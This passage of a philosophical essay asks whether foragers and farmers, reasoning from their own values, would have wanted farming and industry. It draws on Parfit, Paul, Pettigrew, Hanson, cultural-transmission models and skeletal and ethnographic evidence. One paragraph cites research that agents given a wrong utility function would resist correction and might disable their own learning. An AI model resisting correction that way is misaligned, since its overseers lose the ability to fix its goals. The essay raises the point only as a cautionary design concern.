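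On Parfit's view, it need not be arbitrary for the young man to side with his present self. Parfit discussed a similar case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which someone who values sex, risk and strong emotions expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. On one theory of rationality, a person should give equal weight to all his present and future desires, so the young man would have to think twice about signing a radical petition that might embarrass his conservative middle-aged self. This advice makes sense if his values are like a taste for certain foods. But Parfit argued that if he thinks his later values will be worthless, he cannot rationally give them the same weight as the values he now believes are justified.

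Someone who expects to grow wiser may have reason to defer to his later self. Parfit replied that if a person can predict a particular change of mind, and believes that the later view will be better justified, he has in effect already changed his mind. His reply doesn't cover someone who expects to grow wiser without knowing what he will learn. That person has reason to leave his later self free to act on what he learns, which the Russian refuses to do.

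Parfit also took seriously the thought that it is arrogant to assume one's present values are right. He answered that consistent humility requires giving equal weight to the values of everyone who is as likely to be right, not just to those of one's later self. By the same reasoning, foragers who doubted their own values would have no special reason to defer to their farming descendants, and should give as much weight to the values of a wise outsider.

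Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argued that Parfit's example undermines itself. Parfit says that only the self who received a promise can release someone from it, and that a promise cannot bind a different self. But if the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man had no right to sign away the older man's inheritance. Beck added that the wife will also have changed after twenty years, so she may no longer be the self who made the promise, and by the same logic she may no longer be married to him.

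Beck's objection is stronger when applied to generations, since grandparents and grandchildren are different people on any theory of personal identity. But the objection concerns what the young man had a right to do, and even without that right he could have had good reason, by his own values, to try. His wife's position raises a more practical problem for a society, because the priests or elders it appoints to guard its values may come to share the new ones.

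### Changes that people cannot evaluate beforehand

Parfit's Russian knows what his later self will want and despises it. The philosopher L. A. Paul (2019) discusses choices in which people know much less. Suppose you can become a vampire, and a friend who has done it says you can't know what it is like until you become one. You would have to make an irreversible choice without being able to compare the two lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes an experience as transformative in Paul's sense if it both teaches people something they could not have learned otherwise and changes their core preferences. Paul's main example is having a child.

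If village life was transformative for foragers, they could not have filled in a table like the one above. Several philosophers think Paul overstates the problem. According to the encyclopedia, Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like, and Nathaniel Sharadin argues that prospective parents can predict they will be short of sleep and money. Others attribute the problem to weak imagination rather than a special kind of ignorance. Paul has replied to Harman that parenthood is not transformative for someone who knows enough beforehand.

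The value-preservation argument depends partly on whether a society cares about how life feels or about what people do. Foragers could learn that villagers neglect their dead or lock up their food without knowing how it feels to be a villager. If they valued caring for the dead and sharing food for their own sake, they knew enough to judge that part of the future. They would have had much more trouble judging whether a farmer's attachment to his own field makes up for the work, because that depends on how the farmer's life feels.

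Testimony from people who had already changed their way of life would have been of limited help. Sarah Moss, another philosopher the encyclopedia discusses, points out that statistics about other people are a poor guide for someone who cannot rule out being an exception. A forager might hear that most people who moved to the village were glad they did, but not know whether those people were unusual to begin with.

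The encyclopedia's account of love may be a better comparison with farming than becoming a vampire is. Smiling at a new acquaintance does not transform anyone, and neither does having coffee or dinner together. But after decades, two people may share a bond that neither could have imagined at the start. If people took up farming in similarly small steps, they may not have faced the choice Paul describes at any one step.

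### Giving weight to later values

In a book he summarized on the blog Open for Debate, Pettigrew describes Aneri, who is choosing between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction. She would find police work frustrating now, but she expects the job to make her value conformity more. Police work would then suit her new values slightly better than conservation suits her present ones. Pettigrew thinks she should treat herself as a group of her past, present and future selves, and choose by a weighted average of their values.

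The society in the example could do the same. If it gives its descendants' values a weight of a, and its own a weight of 1 − a, each unit of rites counts for 3(1 − a) points. Keeping the old values then scores 40 − 30a, while the change with modest wealth still scores 25. The change scores higher once the descendants' values have more than half the weight.

But this calculation counts the values of people who will never exist if the society keeps its values. Suppose the society instead judges each future only by the values people hold in that future or held before it. Keeping the old values scores 40 again, and the change scores 25 however the old and new values are weighted, because it scores 25 by both. So a society that wants to be fair to its descendants must decide whether merely possible descendants count.

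It must also put different people's values on a common scale. If the descendants cared about wealth twice as intensely, they would score 25 units at 50 points, and even the second calculation would favor the change if their values were weighted above 0.6. The society would then have some reason to raise descendants who are easily pleased, a milder form of the hedonistic agent's mistake.

Pettigrew discusses a related problem in his work on nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. One test of whether a nudge was legitimate is whether the person approves of it afterwards. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that the nudge may have produced this approval by changing the person's values. Pettigrew proposes his weighted average as a better test because it also includes the person's earlier values.

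Foragers who wanted their descendants to be content by the descendants' own standards already had a reason to weigh later values. Pettigrew's argument gives other foragers such a reason only if what is true of one person's successive selves is also true of ancestors and descendants. The two cases differ in that Aneri will live through the results of her choice, whereas a forager will never meet his great-great-grandchildren.

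### Values that one might be wrong about

In *Can We Change Values?*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, the philosopher Agnes Callard described a way of changing one's values that does not fit the standard argument. She thinks that to value something is to be disposed to believe it is valuable, to want to engage with it, and to have feelings about it, such as grief at its loss. People can improve their beliefs by testing them and discarding the false ones, but they improve their values by coming to appreciate more fully something whose worth they only dimly grasp. Exercise, for example, may really be good in a way that someone who dislikes it can only faintly see.

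A young forager might feel there is something admirable in how villagers tend the trees their grandparents planted, without being able to say what it is. She might live with the villagers for a year to find out. The year may be a waste by her present values, since she does not yet care much about trees, but her choice does not seem irrational.

Hanson, the other speaker, thought Callard had described only one of many ways to change one's values. A person can notice that one of his values leads to horrible results, compare his judgments across similar cases, or choose to spend time with people who care about different things. He can question any one value while holding others fixed, just as he questions one belief by relying on others. Callard replied that such changes are shallow, because people protect whatever they care about most. Hanson was not convinced that her method allows larger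 changes than his.

Either view gives a rational person reason to let her values change in some ways. But Callard distinguishes changing one's values from undergoing a change, as one might by taking a pill. Her account can be used to defend the forager who goes to the village to learn, but not a drift in values that nobody sought. If Garfinkel is right that nobody chose the move to farming as a whole, much of the historical change was drift of this kind. The account is also open to abuse, because the middle-aged Russian could say that he has finally come to appreciate what a family estate is worth, and it would be hard to tell whether he had or was just greedy.

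A society may also be unsure whether its values are right. Suppose it cares about what is really good and thinks there is a probability p that the rites are worthless. Keeping its values then has an expected score of 40 − 30p, so a change that brings modest wealth becomes worthwhile when p is above one half. The arithmetic is the same as with Pettigrew's weights, but here the society counts its descendants' view only to the extent that it expects them to be right. If they abandon the rites after a careful argument, that is some evidence that the rites were worthless, but it is no evidence if they abandon them because a conqueror burned the shrine.

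Such a society has more reason to protect its ways of finding out what is good than its present values. Everitt and colleagues raise the same concern about their realistic agents, which would resist correction if their designers gave them the wrong utility function. An agent built to revise its utility function as it learned might turn off its own learning if it were poorly designed. A band might likewise preserve its mistakes by forbidding all argument about its customs. But if it allowed every argument, it might be talked out of something true, so uncertainty alone is not enough to decide how open to change it should be.

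### Hanson's puzzle

In his blog post *Old Folks See Culture Change*, Hanson asks why communities take up new values so easily if rational agents protect the ones they have. People do fear mind control more than lies, and Americans refuse to give up their units of measurement or daylight saving time, though Hanson says most analysts think they should. Yet he writes that within his lifetime religion and patriotism have declined greatly, parents have come to give their children far more attention, and norms about sex and marriage have changed. In his view, new arguments did not cause these changes, since people had heard and rejected the same arguments decades earlier.

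Hanson accepts standard decision theory, in which values stay fixed, so he concludes that what people call their values must be subgoals, which they change to serve a deeper, fixed value. He tentatively suggests that this deeper value is the respect of one's associates. On this account, people adopt whatever the prestigious members of their community admire, and change when those members admire something new. He points out that this value could guide an individual but not a community, which has no associates to impress.

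If Hanson were right, the values that came with farming would have given foragers little reason to prevent it. Their descendants could earn respect in a village by obeying the chief, just as foragers had earned it in a band by mocking anyone who gave orders. But his suggestion fits some people badly, such as religious minorities who have kept their faith for centuries among neighbors who despised them for it. They may have cared only about respect from one another, but Hanson would then need to explain why they did not seek it from the majority, who had more prestige to offer. Hanson himself sees a difficulty in that people sometimes choose to leave one culture for another.

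A commenter on his post suggested more simply that what people call their values may not correspond to the utility functions that decision theorists use to describe consistent choices. A person who sincerely says he values humility but copies his friends' boastful manners may not have a consistent set of preferences to protect.

Part of the puzzle also disappears if a community is not an agent. Each member may have reason to copy successful people without checking every habit, since much useful knowledge comes without explanations. A young forager who copies the best hunter may copy his contempt for old people along with his way of making arrows. If everyone does this, the community's values can change without anyone deciding that they should. So the fact that new values spread easily is weak evidence that people did not mind losing the old ones, since it may be that nobody was in a position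 to protect them.

### From parents to children

Parents are in a better position than most people to protect their values, because they can try to pass them on. Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, model what happens when many families do this at once. Suppose that everyone holds one of two sets of values, i or j, and that a share q of the population holds i. Parents who hold i pass it on directly with probability d_i. If they fail, their child copies someone picked at random from the whole population, who holds i with probability q. The chance that the child ends up with the parents' values is therefore

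P_ii = d_i + (1 − d_i)q

and the share of people who hold i changes over time at the rate

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(d_i − d_j).

For example, suppose that a fifth of the families in a village keep the old rites. Half of these parents succeed in passing the rites on directly, while only a tenth of the other parents pass on their own values, because they make less effort. The remaining children copy a random neighbor. Then 60 percent of the children from the traditional families will keep the rites, and so will 18 percent of the other children. In one generation the share of people who keep the rites rises from 20 to 26.4 percent.

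Bisin and Verdier explain parents' effort to pass on their values by what they call *imperfect empathy*. Parents love their children and can predict how they will live, but they judge that life by their own values rather than the child's. For example, a devout mother feels sorry for her godless son even though he is rich and contented. Parents in this model are like realistic agents, since they judge their children's future by their present values and foresee that children with other values will act differently.

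Parents in a majority try less hard to teach their children their own values than parents in a minority do, because they can rely on the neighbors to teach them. Suppose that raising the chance of success to d takes effort d²/2. Let q be the share of the population with the parent's values, and Δ_i how much worse the parent thinks a child's life would be with the other values. The parent then chooses d_i = (1 − q)Δ_i, and the population settles at q = Δ_i / (Δ_i + Δ_j), so neither set of values disappears. If Δ is three times as large for traditional parents as for other parents, three quarters of the population will end up traditional.

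Bisin and Verdier write in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization* that much of the research in this field began from evidence that ethnic and religious traits persist for generations, as the model predicts. But that prediction depends on parents being able to offset a hostile environment. In another version of the model, a child takes on the parents' values directly only if the first outsider the child meets shares them. A minority below a certain size then dies out, because parents can't pass on their values without enough neighbors who share them. Forager parents whose children played with village children every day may have been in this situation.

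The result depends on imperfect empathy. In a companion paper, Bisin and Verdier (2001) showed that if parents judged their children's lives by the children's own preferences, the population would end up with a single set of values. Bulte and Horan (2011), in *Intergenerational transmission of preferences*, found that both history and people's expectations determine which set that would be.

A group's values can survive even if another group has more children. In the model, the values of the group with more children take over completely if parents make no choices about teaching. If parents can choose how hard to teach their values, both sets survive, although the group with more children ends up with a larger share of the population. Farmers may well have outnumbered foragers partly by having larger families. But the model has the two groups living side by side, with neither driving the other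 off its land, so it describes conversion much better than conquest.

The parents' efforts also partly cancel each other out. In the village example, the share of traditional families depends only on the gap between the two success rates, 50 percent and 10 percent. If both groups reduced their rates by 10 points, the village would change in the same way and everyone would save effort. But no parent can gain by being the first to stop. A society in which every family acts rationally can therefore put great effort into preserving its values and still see them change.

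Bisin and Verdier assume throughout that parents prefer children who share their values, but they note that this need not follow from imperfect empathy if people with different values have different options. In the rites example, for example, a parent would score a traditional child's life at 40 and a wealthy, faithless child's life at 60, and so would have reason to raise the second child. Forager parents could have encouraged their children to become farmers for the same reason, without giving up any of their own values, if they thought the food and safety were worth more than what the children would stop caring about.

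## Would foragers have wanted farming, and farmers industry, had they seen the results?

Forager parents might have accepted farming for their children if it brought enough extra food and safety. But the first farmers probably got less food for each hour of work than foragers did, and their children seem to have been ill more often, though they may have had more of them. An English farmer of 1700 would have faced a different choice, because industry eventually kept almost every child alive while much of what he held sacred disappeared.

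### Food per hour of work

No one can directly measure how long prehistoric people worked for their food, so the economist Samuel Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging*, used records of more recent foragers and of farmers with hand tools. He divided the food energy people obtained by all the hours they spent on it. For farmers, these hours included husking and grinding, as well as growing grain that later rotted in storage or was used as seed. Foragers got about 1,662 kilocalories per hour and cereal farmers about 1,041, or 63 percent as much. At these rates, someone who needs 2,000 kilocalories a day has to forage for about an hour and a quarter or farm for almost two hours.

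Farmers also had to wait months for their food and relied on fewer species. Bowles adjusted for both by calculating the farmers' return as

μE / (P + sH(1 + δd))

where E is the edible energy in the harvest, P the hours of processing and H the hours in the field. The factor s is the whole harvest divided by what remains after storage losses and seed, d is the average wait in years, and δ is the yearly rate at which waiting reduces the value of food. The factor μ converts an uncertain harvest into the smaller, steady harvest that would be worth as much. To estimate it, Bowles used the number of children that Kenyan women with different amounts of land had raised to the age of five. In his example, a woman with 17 acres and wildly varying harvests does only as well as she would with 12 acres and steady ones. He set μ at 0.92 for farmers who relied on two crops and 0.98 for foragers who ate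 nine species. With these adjustments, farming returned 58 percent as much as foraging.

The estimates are rough, but most of the known biases favor the farmers. Their crops had improved over thousands of years of selection, many of them had metal tools, and farmers had long since driven foragers off the richest land. But returns varied so much among foragers that the chance of a gap this large arising by luck is nearly 8 percent on one standard test, though half a percent on another. Bowles said in WGBH's *Why Humans Took Up Farming* (2013) that farming "was not a bargain." The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that farming was an easier living from the start, but not to establish how much harder it was.

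### Height and disease

Children who are often hungry or ill tend to grow into shorter adults. Early farmers in Europe were shorter than the foragers before them, but farming reached much of Europe with migrants, who may simply have inherited a smaller build. In *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the two explanations by comparing the height of each of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the height predicted from that person's DNA.

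Compared with earlier foragers, people of the Neolithic, when farming arrived, were 3.82 centimeters shorter than expected from their genetic scores. With fuller controls for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 centimeters, which could be due to chance. This is modest evidence of worse health, because the sample included only 23 foragers and the genetic scores accounted for only about 8 percent of the variation in height.

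Most other skeletal evidence is consistent with this. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, a review article, reports that since the 1980s researchers have usually found that adults got shorter and signs of bone disease increased when people took up farming. In a few places, height stayed the same or rose slightly. The review attributes the usual pattern to a narrower diet, a greater risk of famine and the infections that spread in permanent settlements.

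How bad farming looked would have depended on when a forager saw it. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, studied 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and found stunted growth after farming arrived, followed by some 6,000 years of gradual recovery. Marciniak and colleagues also found a recovery, with Iron Age people 3.27 centimeters taller than Neolithic people, relative to expected height. A forager visiting an early village would have seen sickly children but perhaps no chief, while one visiting a later town might have seen healthier children, though some of them would have been slaves.

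Farming may not have caused all of the harm attributed to it. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* covers 30,000 years in the central Mediterranean and describes trends in growth and diet that continued for millennia before and after the change to farming.

### The Agta of the Philippines

Leisure can't be measured from skeletons, so anthropologists have studied living foragers who are taking up farm work. The Agta of the northern Philippines fish, hunt and gather, and some now also work in rice fields. Foragers and farmers usually live in different places and have different customs, which makes them hard to compare, but comparing Agta camps avoids this problem.

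For *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time*, Dyble, Thorley and colleagues (2019) recorded what 359 people in ten Agta camps were doing, making 10,706 observations in total. The share of work outside camp that wasn't foraging, and was mainly farm labor, ranged from zero in some camps to as much as 80 percent in others. People in the camps that did more of this other work worked more overall and had less leisure. According to the University of Cambridge, the Agta who mainly farmed worked outside camp for about 30 hours a week, compared with 20 for those who foraged.

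Women in the camps most involved in farming had half as much leisure as women in the camps that only foraged, while men's leisure showed no clear change. Adults spent 72 percent of their leisure near at least one other adult, so the women probably gave up company as well as rest.

Their health was worse too. Page, Viguier and colleagues (2016), in *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers suggest adaptive mechanism for the Neolithic expansion*, tested the blood of 345 Agta and found more viral and worm infections in settled camps, where more children also died. Yet women who settled and farmed had more surviving children, because they gave birth more often. *Demography of grandmothering* (Page, Dyble and colleagues, 2025) gives a rate of 7.7 births for a settled mother and 6.6 for a mobile one. More than a third of all Agta children died before age 15.

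Suppose a mobile woman has 6.6 children and loses a third of them. She buries 2.2 and raises 4.4. A settled woman with 7.7 children can lose 3.3 and still raise 4.4. If she loses 3, she both raises and buries more children than the mobile woman. Biologists would count her as more successful, but she might not, given the additional deaths.

The Agta are an imperfect stand-in for prehistoric foragers. Few of them own rice fields, so most of those who farm work on other people's land, and wet rice yields much more than the first cereals did. Foraging also provides them with more food than it would have provided prehistoric foragers, because they trade about half of their meat and fish to farmers. They get about 1.4 kilograms of rice for a kilogram of meat, and that rice has two and a half times as many calories as the meat.

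The link between farming and large families is also less general than researchers once assumed. Page, Ringen and colleagues (2024), in *Women's subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures, but context matters*, compared 10,250 women in 27 small-scale societies. Women in societies classed as farming did not have more children than women in those classed as foraging. But individual women who farmed more had more children, by about a third of a child for each standard deviation increase in farming. So a forager who started farming could reasonably have expected a somewhat larger family, but her society would not necessarily have outgrown its neighbors.

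### The "worst mistake"

In 1987 the scientist Jared Diamond published an essay in *Discover* magazine calling farming the worst mistake in the history of the human race. *The Concept of Fertility in the Field of Fruit Growing*, a history of ideas about agriculture, quotes him as calling it "a catastrophe from which we have never recovered". Diamond argued that farming had brought malnutrition, epidemics and class divisions, and had made women's lives worse. Part of his evidence came from Dickson Mounds, a burial site in Illinois. After people there took up intensive maize farming, defects in tooth enamel rose by nearly half, and estimated life expectancy at birth fell from about 26 years to 19.

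This kind of evidence is harder to interpret than Diamond suggested. In *The Osteological Paradox* (1992), the anthropologist James Wood and colleagues pointed out that a child who dies of a fever within days leaves undamaged bones, because illness takes time to mark the skeleton. A cemetery full of damaged bones may therefore hold people who were tough enough, or well enough fed, to survive their illnesses. The average age at death also falls when birth rates rise, because more of the dead are small children, even if nobody's risk of dying has changed. This is a serious problem for the life expectancy figures from Dickson Mounds, but a smaller one for the evidence on height.

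Foraging was also harder than Diamond's sources implied. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins had called foragers the original affluent society and argued that they worked only two to four hours a day. Dyble and colleagues note that later studies found great variation between groups, large seasonal swings in food and long hours spent processing food in camp. In their own data, Agta adults spent 29 percent of daylight hours working outside camp, but they also spent 24 percent on chores and 12 percent on childcare.

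A more basic objection is that Diamond judged farming by health, leisure and equality. Mobile foragers seem to have cared about all three, but they may also have cared about other things that farming offered. A woman who wanted a large family could have one more easily if she didn't have to carry each infant from camp to camp, though a woman who dreaded another birth would have seen no benefit in this. An old man with bad knees didn't have to keep up or be left behind if he lived in a fixed house. Settled people could also live near the graves of their dead, although they had to live near one another's sewage too.

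Stored grain looks like farming's clearest gain because it can feed children through a bad winter, but Bowles calculated that storage losses roughly cancel the safety a family would gain by keeping an extra year's grain. He estimated that farmers lost about a tenth of their stored cereals to rot and pests, and more to thieves. Foragers who have a bad week can often eat with luckier neighbors, whereas a drought can ruin every field in a valley at once. *Nutrition and Health in Human Evolution*, another review, describes food crises and famine as permanent threats since the Neolithic.

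Bowles has also suggested that people took up farming partly because crops and stored food are easier to own than wild food. Some foragers would have welcomed this, especially those who worked hard and were tired of feeding lazy relatives. But in a band that despised stinginess, most people would have thought private food stores were one of the worst things about the village.

Most members of a mobile band would probably not have wanted to live in an early farming village once they knew the facts, and women would have had stronger reasons to refuse. This is far from certain, because a few extra surviving children could outweigh many hours of grinding grain. Foragers would have had much stronger reasons to reject the later kingdoms, which added taxes, masters and slavery to the work. But the foraging nobles of the Pacific Northwest, who kept slaves themselves, might have objected to little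 except the farm work.

At least one forager's opinion of farming survives in something like his own words. Around 1880 Smohalla, a religious leader in what is now the state of Washington, refused to plough and asked, "Shall I take a knife and tear my mother's bosom?" He said that if he did, the earth would not take him to her bosom when he died. Better harvests would not have removed this objection. But American officials were pressing his people to give up their land and settle down, so he was also resisting conquest.

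### What farmers would have seen in industry

Early industrial cities were deadly. In 1841 life expectancy at birth was about 26 years in Liverpool and 45 in largely rural Surrey, according to the statistician William Farr. An English farmer of 1700 who saw only Liverpool would have had good reason to want to prevent industrialization, whatever he thought of the city's morals.

He might have judged the present day very differently. The psychologists Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson estimated in 2013 that in historical societies about 27 percent of children died in their first year and 46 percent before adulthood. Their figures for foragers were almost the same. Today about 4 percent of children worldwide die before the age of 15. If each child's risk is independent, a couple with five children once had about a one in twenty chance of seeing them all grow up, and now has about a four in five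 chance. Thousands of years of farming had brought no comparable gain.

Mowshowitz relied on gains like this when he predicted that an average ancient Greek or Egyptian would come to approve of much in the modern world. Hanson replied, in Lantz's paraphrase, that people should judge increases in power separately from changes in values. He then listed what the visitors would deplore:

- People no longer worship the ancients' gods.
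- They neglect their family lineage and show their elders little respect.
- They talk back to authority.
- They indulge themselves, are more promiscuous, and put romance before devotion to family.
- They command and destroy nature on a vast scale.

Mowshowitz conceded that some people in the past, especially the very religious, would have thought our world very bad. But he argued that most of the lost customs had been necessary for prosperity and social order, which suggests that the visitors would miss them less once they saw that we can do without them. This is plausible for some of these customs. A father who controls his daughter's courtship because a bastard grandchild could ruin the family might relax in a country with contraception and child benefits. But if he thinks unchastity is shameful in itself, he will be appalled that just over half of births in England and Wales took place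 outside marriage in 2021, compared with roughly 2 percent in England around 1700.

Religion is harder to settle, because Mowshowitz and the visitor would disagree about the facts. In *The Narrowing Circle*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern points out that people now exclude from moral concern nearly all the supernatural beings who were once at its center, and justify this by asserting that such beings don't exist. An ancient Egyptian who accepted that Osiris was imaginary might stop minding that the god's temples were empty. But he would have no more reason to take our word for it than we would have to take his. Unless someone convinced him, he would conclude that the modern world had abandoned its greatest benefactors and would probably suffer for it.

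The effect on lineage is mixed. In Page and colleagues' comparison of 27 societies, women in the societies least involved in the market economy had about 5.5 children, and women in those most involved had about 3.5. If the first group lost children at the historical rate and the second at today's, women in both groups would raise about three children each, with the second group slightly ahead. A farmer would have no reason to object at that stage. But family size in most industrial countries has since fallen below two. The chance of having no son is one in eight for a couple who raise three children and one in two for a couple with one child. A farmer who expected his sons' sons to tend his grave could see this as a disaster, even if he learned that his country had ten times as many people as before.

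Hanson and Mowshowitz agreed that a distant future would repel most people at first sight, and Mowshowitz added that most would rather have the prosperity and keep values closer to their own. Hanson suggested that people might come to approve of a strange future if they lived in it long enough, even if they disapproved on hearing it described. If so, the approval of an Egyptian who has spent ten years in Chicago is poor evidence of what his original values favored, because his values may have changed along with his knowledge.

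Mowshowitz's prediction seems more likely to be right for ordinary villagers than for priests, landlords or heads of large households, who would lose their authority as well as everything else on Hanson's list. A peasant woman who had buried three children might tolerate a great deal of modern impiety, and a slave might tolerate all of it. Unlike the benefits of early farming, the survival of children appeals to nearly everyone, including people who mainly want descendants to honor the gods. But Hanson is right that such people would still regard the other changes as a real loss, at least until they examined their own values more closely.

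### People who could choose

Some foragers had seen farming and chose not to take it up. In the 1960s a !Kung man told the anthropologist Richard Lee that he saw no reason to plant when the world held so many mongongo nuts. His neighbors farmed, so he knew what farming was, and his answer is better evidence than any guess about what a forager would have thought. But he was comparing gardening with gathering where nuts were plentiful.

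Others moved in the opposite direction. Benjamin Franklin complained in a 1753 letter that colonists whom Indians had captured and raised often went back to live with the Indians after their relatives ransomed them. Most of the peoples who adopted captives in the eastern woodlands grew maize, so the captives were choosing between two kinds of farming society, though writers still cite such cases as rejections of civilization.

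The Comanche, who hunted bison and herded horses, were closer to foragers than to farmers. They took Cynthia Ann Parker from a Texas settlement in 1836, when she was about nine. By the time Texas Rangers took her back in 1860, she had a husband and three children, and she repeatedly tried to return to the Comanche. In *White into Red* (1973), the historian J. Norman Heard found that a captive's age most influenced such choices, and that those taken as young children were the most likely to stay. This suggests that many captives preferred the life that had formed them, and Parker also had children to go back to, so neither motive was a neutral comparison of the two societies.

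People also choose from the options their neighbors leave them. The Agta who work in rice fields live near farms and have some interest in the work, but Cultural Survival, an organization that supports indigenous peoples, describes them as becoming "a powerless and scorned cultural minority". The introduction to *Alcohol consumption, life history and extinction risk among Raute hunter–gatherers from Nepal* describes how farmers and towns have often shrunk foraging groups or wiped them out. A forager who takes a job after loggers have driven off the game may prefer it to going hungry, but that doesn't show he would have preferred it to living in the forest his grandparents had.

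Even when people choose freely, they usually choose only a small step. Bowles explains why foragers might sensibly have planted a little even though farming was less rewarding than foraging on average. Planting replaced their least rewarding foraging, such as digging for the poorest roots, rather than the hunting of large game. As they planted more, they would have had to give up better and better wild foods, and the advantage would have disappeared. The first gardens therefore show only that people preferred a little planting to their least rewarding foraging.

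Small steps can also harm everyone when enough people take them. Suppose that twenty families share a valley, and that each family that fences a field gains 10 units of food but drives away game, which leaves every other family with 1 unit less. Each family does better by fencing, whatever the others do. But if all twenty fence, each gains 10 units and loses 19, so they are all worse off than if none had. The fact that every family chose to fence therefore doesn't show that they preferred the fenced valley to the open one.

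Farmers who left for the factories made a larger choice, but they too were not choosing an industrial society. In the 1830s, thousands of young women left New England farms for the textile mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, where most stayed for a few years. They wanted their own wages, which some saved for marriage or used to help their families. When the owners cut wages in 1834, hundreds of them walked out. Their decision to take mill work shows that it was better than what the farm offered them, at least for a while. It doesn't show that they would have approved of the society that followed. Many of them went to church every Sunday, and a woman who worked in a mill so that she could marry well was not endorsing a country where her great-grandchildren might neither marry nor go to church.

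In a conversation that Lantz paraphrased, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that people can accept a change of 1 percent in each generation even if it eventually adds up to a very different world. If each generation kept 99 percent of its parents' values, about 2 percent of the original values would remain after 400 generations, roughly the number since farming began. The first generation could have been horrified by the total change even if every generation was content with its own.

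## Would their own values, thought through, have led to ours?

A farmer horrified by the industrial world could still be making a mistake, by his own standards, if he prevented it. Suppose a Roman landowner defends slavery because he believes that slaves cannot run their own lives and that no rich city could do without them. Both beliefs are false. If learning this would lead him to condemn slavery, preventing abolition would go against his own values.

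Whether real farmers' values, thought through, would have led to ours depends on what it means to think values through. Philosophers have several accounts of this. On all of them, slavery is the most promising example of a change farmers would have reached by reflection, and ancestor worship is a harder case. Many farming peoples fed their dead, asked them for help and feared their anger, and few people in Western industrial countries do so now. Westerners may have corrected a mistake, or they may have lost something their ancestors would have kept after any amount of thought.

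### A better-informed self

According to *ideal-advisor theories*, something is good for a person if a fully informed and rational version of that person would want it for him. In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and longs for milk, but is dehydrated and would be made worse by it. Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows all about his body and circumstances, would want him to want clear fluids instead. This advice has authority for Lonnie because Lonnie-Plus starts from Lonnie's own desires and adds only knowledge and clear thinking.

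In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) applied a similar idea to all of humanity. He wanted to give a very powerful AI a goal that would not fix its programmers' moral opinions forever. He defined people's extrapolated volition as what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. One of his examples is Fred, a hunter-gatherer, who asks for box A because he wrongly thinks it contains a diamond, which is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B.

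Yudkowsky sorted the conclusions a person might reach by thinking through his values according to their distance from who he is now. In his example, Fred would accept a short-distance conclusion as soon as someone explained it. He would accept a medium-distance one only after long education and argument, though it would seem obvious in retrospect. He would find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

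The ancient Greeks seem able to have come part of the way to abolition without much change in their values. Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that if shuttles could weave by themselves, masters would have no need of slaves. In *Shame and Necessity* (1993), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that most Greeks considered slavery necessary and enslavement a terrible misfortune, but did not claim that the institution was just. To get that far, someone with this view only has to learn that a rich society can manage without slaves. Morris wrote for PBS that farming could not function without forced labor. Even if that is true, necessity no longer excuses slavery once machines can do the work.

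Aristotle also thought that some people are slaves by nature, and that belief would take longer to correct. Yudkowsky's example of Fred suggests how it might be corrected. Fred decides to murder Steve out of hatred but says he is protecting others. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, so if he hated Steve less, his plan would horrify him. A master who says that slavery benefits the slave, and who believes that profit never justifies cruelty, is in much the same position. But a master who openly believes that profit justifies cruelty has no such conflict for an advisor to resolve.

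The history of Chinese thought suggests that information about ghosts would not have settled the question of ancestor worship. In the fifth century BC the philosopher Mozi argued that ghosts were real, yet he condemned lavish funerals and long mourning as a waste. Two centuries later the Confucian Xunzi defended full funerals and three years of mourning, although he held that only common people took the rites to be about serving ghosts. For the educated, he thought, the rites gave proper form to grief and remembrance. An advisor who told Xunzi that his father's ghost did not exist would not have changed his view of the rites, because he already believed this.

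Yudkowsky asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagined Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000, and thought that even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage and might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea. He was sure that the future would horrify people today as well, "because things will get better." But a worse future would also horrify them, so their horror would be poor evidence of whether things had improved. A better question is whether the abolitionists' disgust would have survived reflection. Many of them argued that all people descend from Adam and Eve, which gave them a reason to distrust that disgust.

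Yudkowsky suggested that when the person we would become after long reflection is hard to understand, we should be more willing to let that person's values rule out actions than require them. If we would probably come to value cheesecake for reasons we can't now grasp, we need not fill our lives with it, but we should stop people from destroying it. By the same rule, a farmer who had lost interest in his ancestors, but was unsure what he would think after more reflection, should at least leave their graves alone.

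### Korsgaard's reply to Morris

Morris's theory leaves little room for correcting a society's values, because it treats them as the form biological values take under a given way of life. *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self*, a reply by the philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2015) printed in Morris's book, distinguishes the values a society actually holds from the moral values people ought to hold. Morris considered the distinction meaningless.

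Korsgaard's distinction matches how people think about their own values. A peasant who believes he should obey the king thinks he really owes the king obedience, not merely that obedience suits farming societies, so he must allow that he could be mistaken. If someone convinces him that the king is not a god, he loses his reason to obey, even if obedience still keeps the granaries full.

This makes the farmer open to correction but doesn't determine where correction would take him. For that, Korsgaard needs an argument she draws from Kant, which Korsgaard, in *Valuing Our Humanity*, traces back to a paper she published in 1986. Applied to a slaveholder, it runs roughly as follows:

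1. A rational person cannot choose to pursue something without taking it to be good.
2. Most of what the slaveholder pursues, such as a fine harvest, is good only because it matters to him.
3. By treating it as worth pursuing, he treats himself as someone whose concerns give people reasons to act.
4. He has this standing because he can value things, and the slave can value things too.

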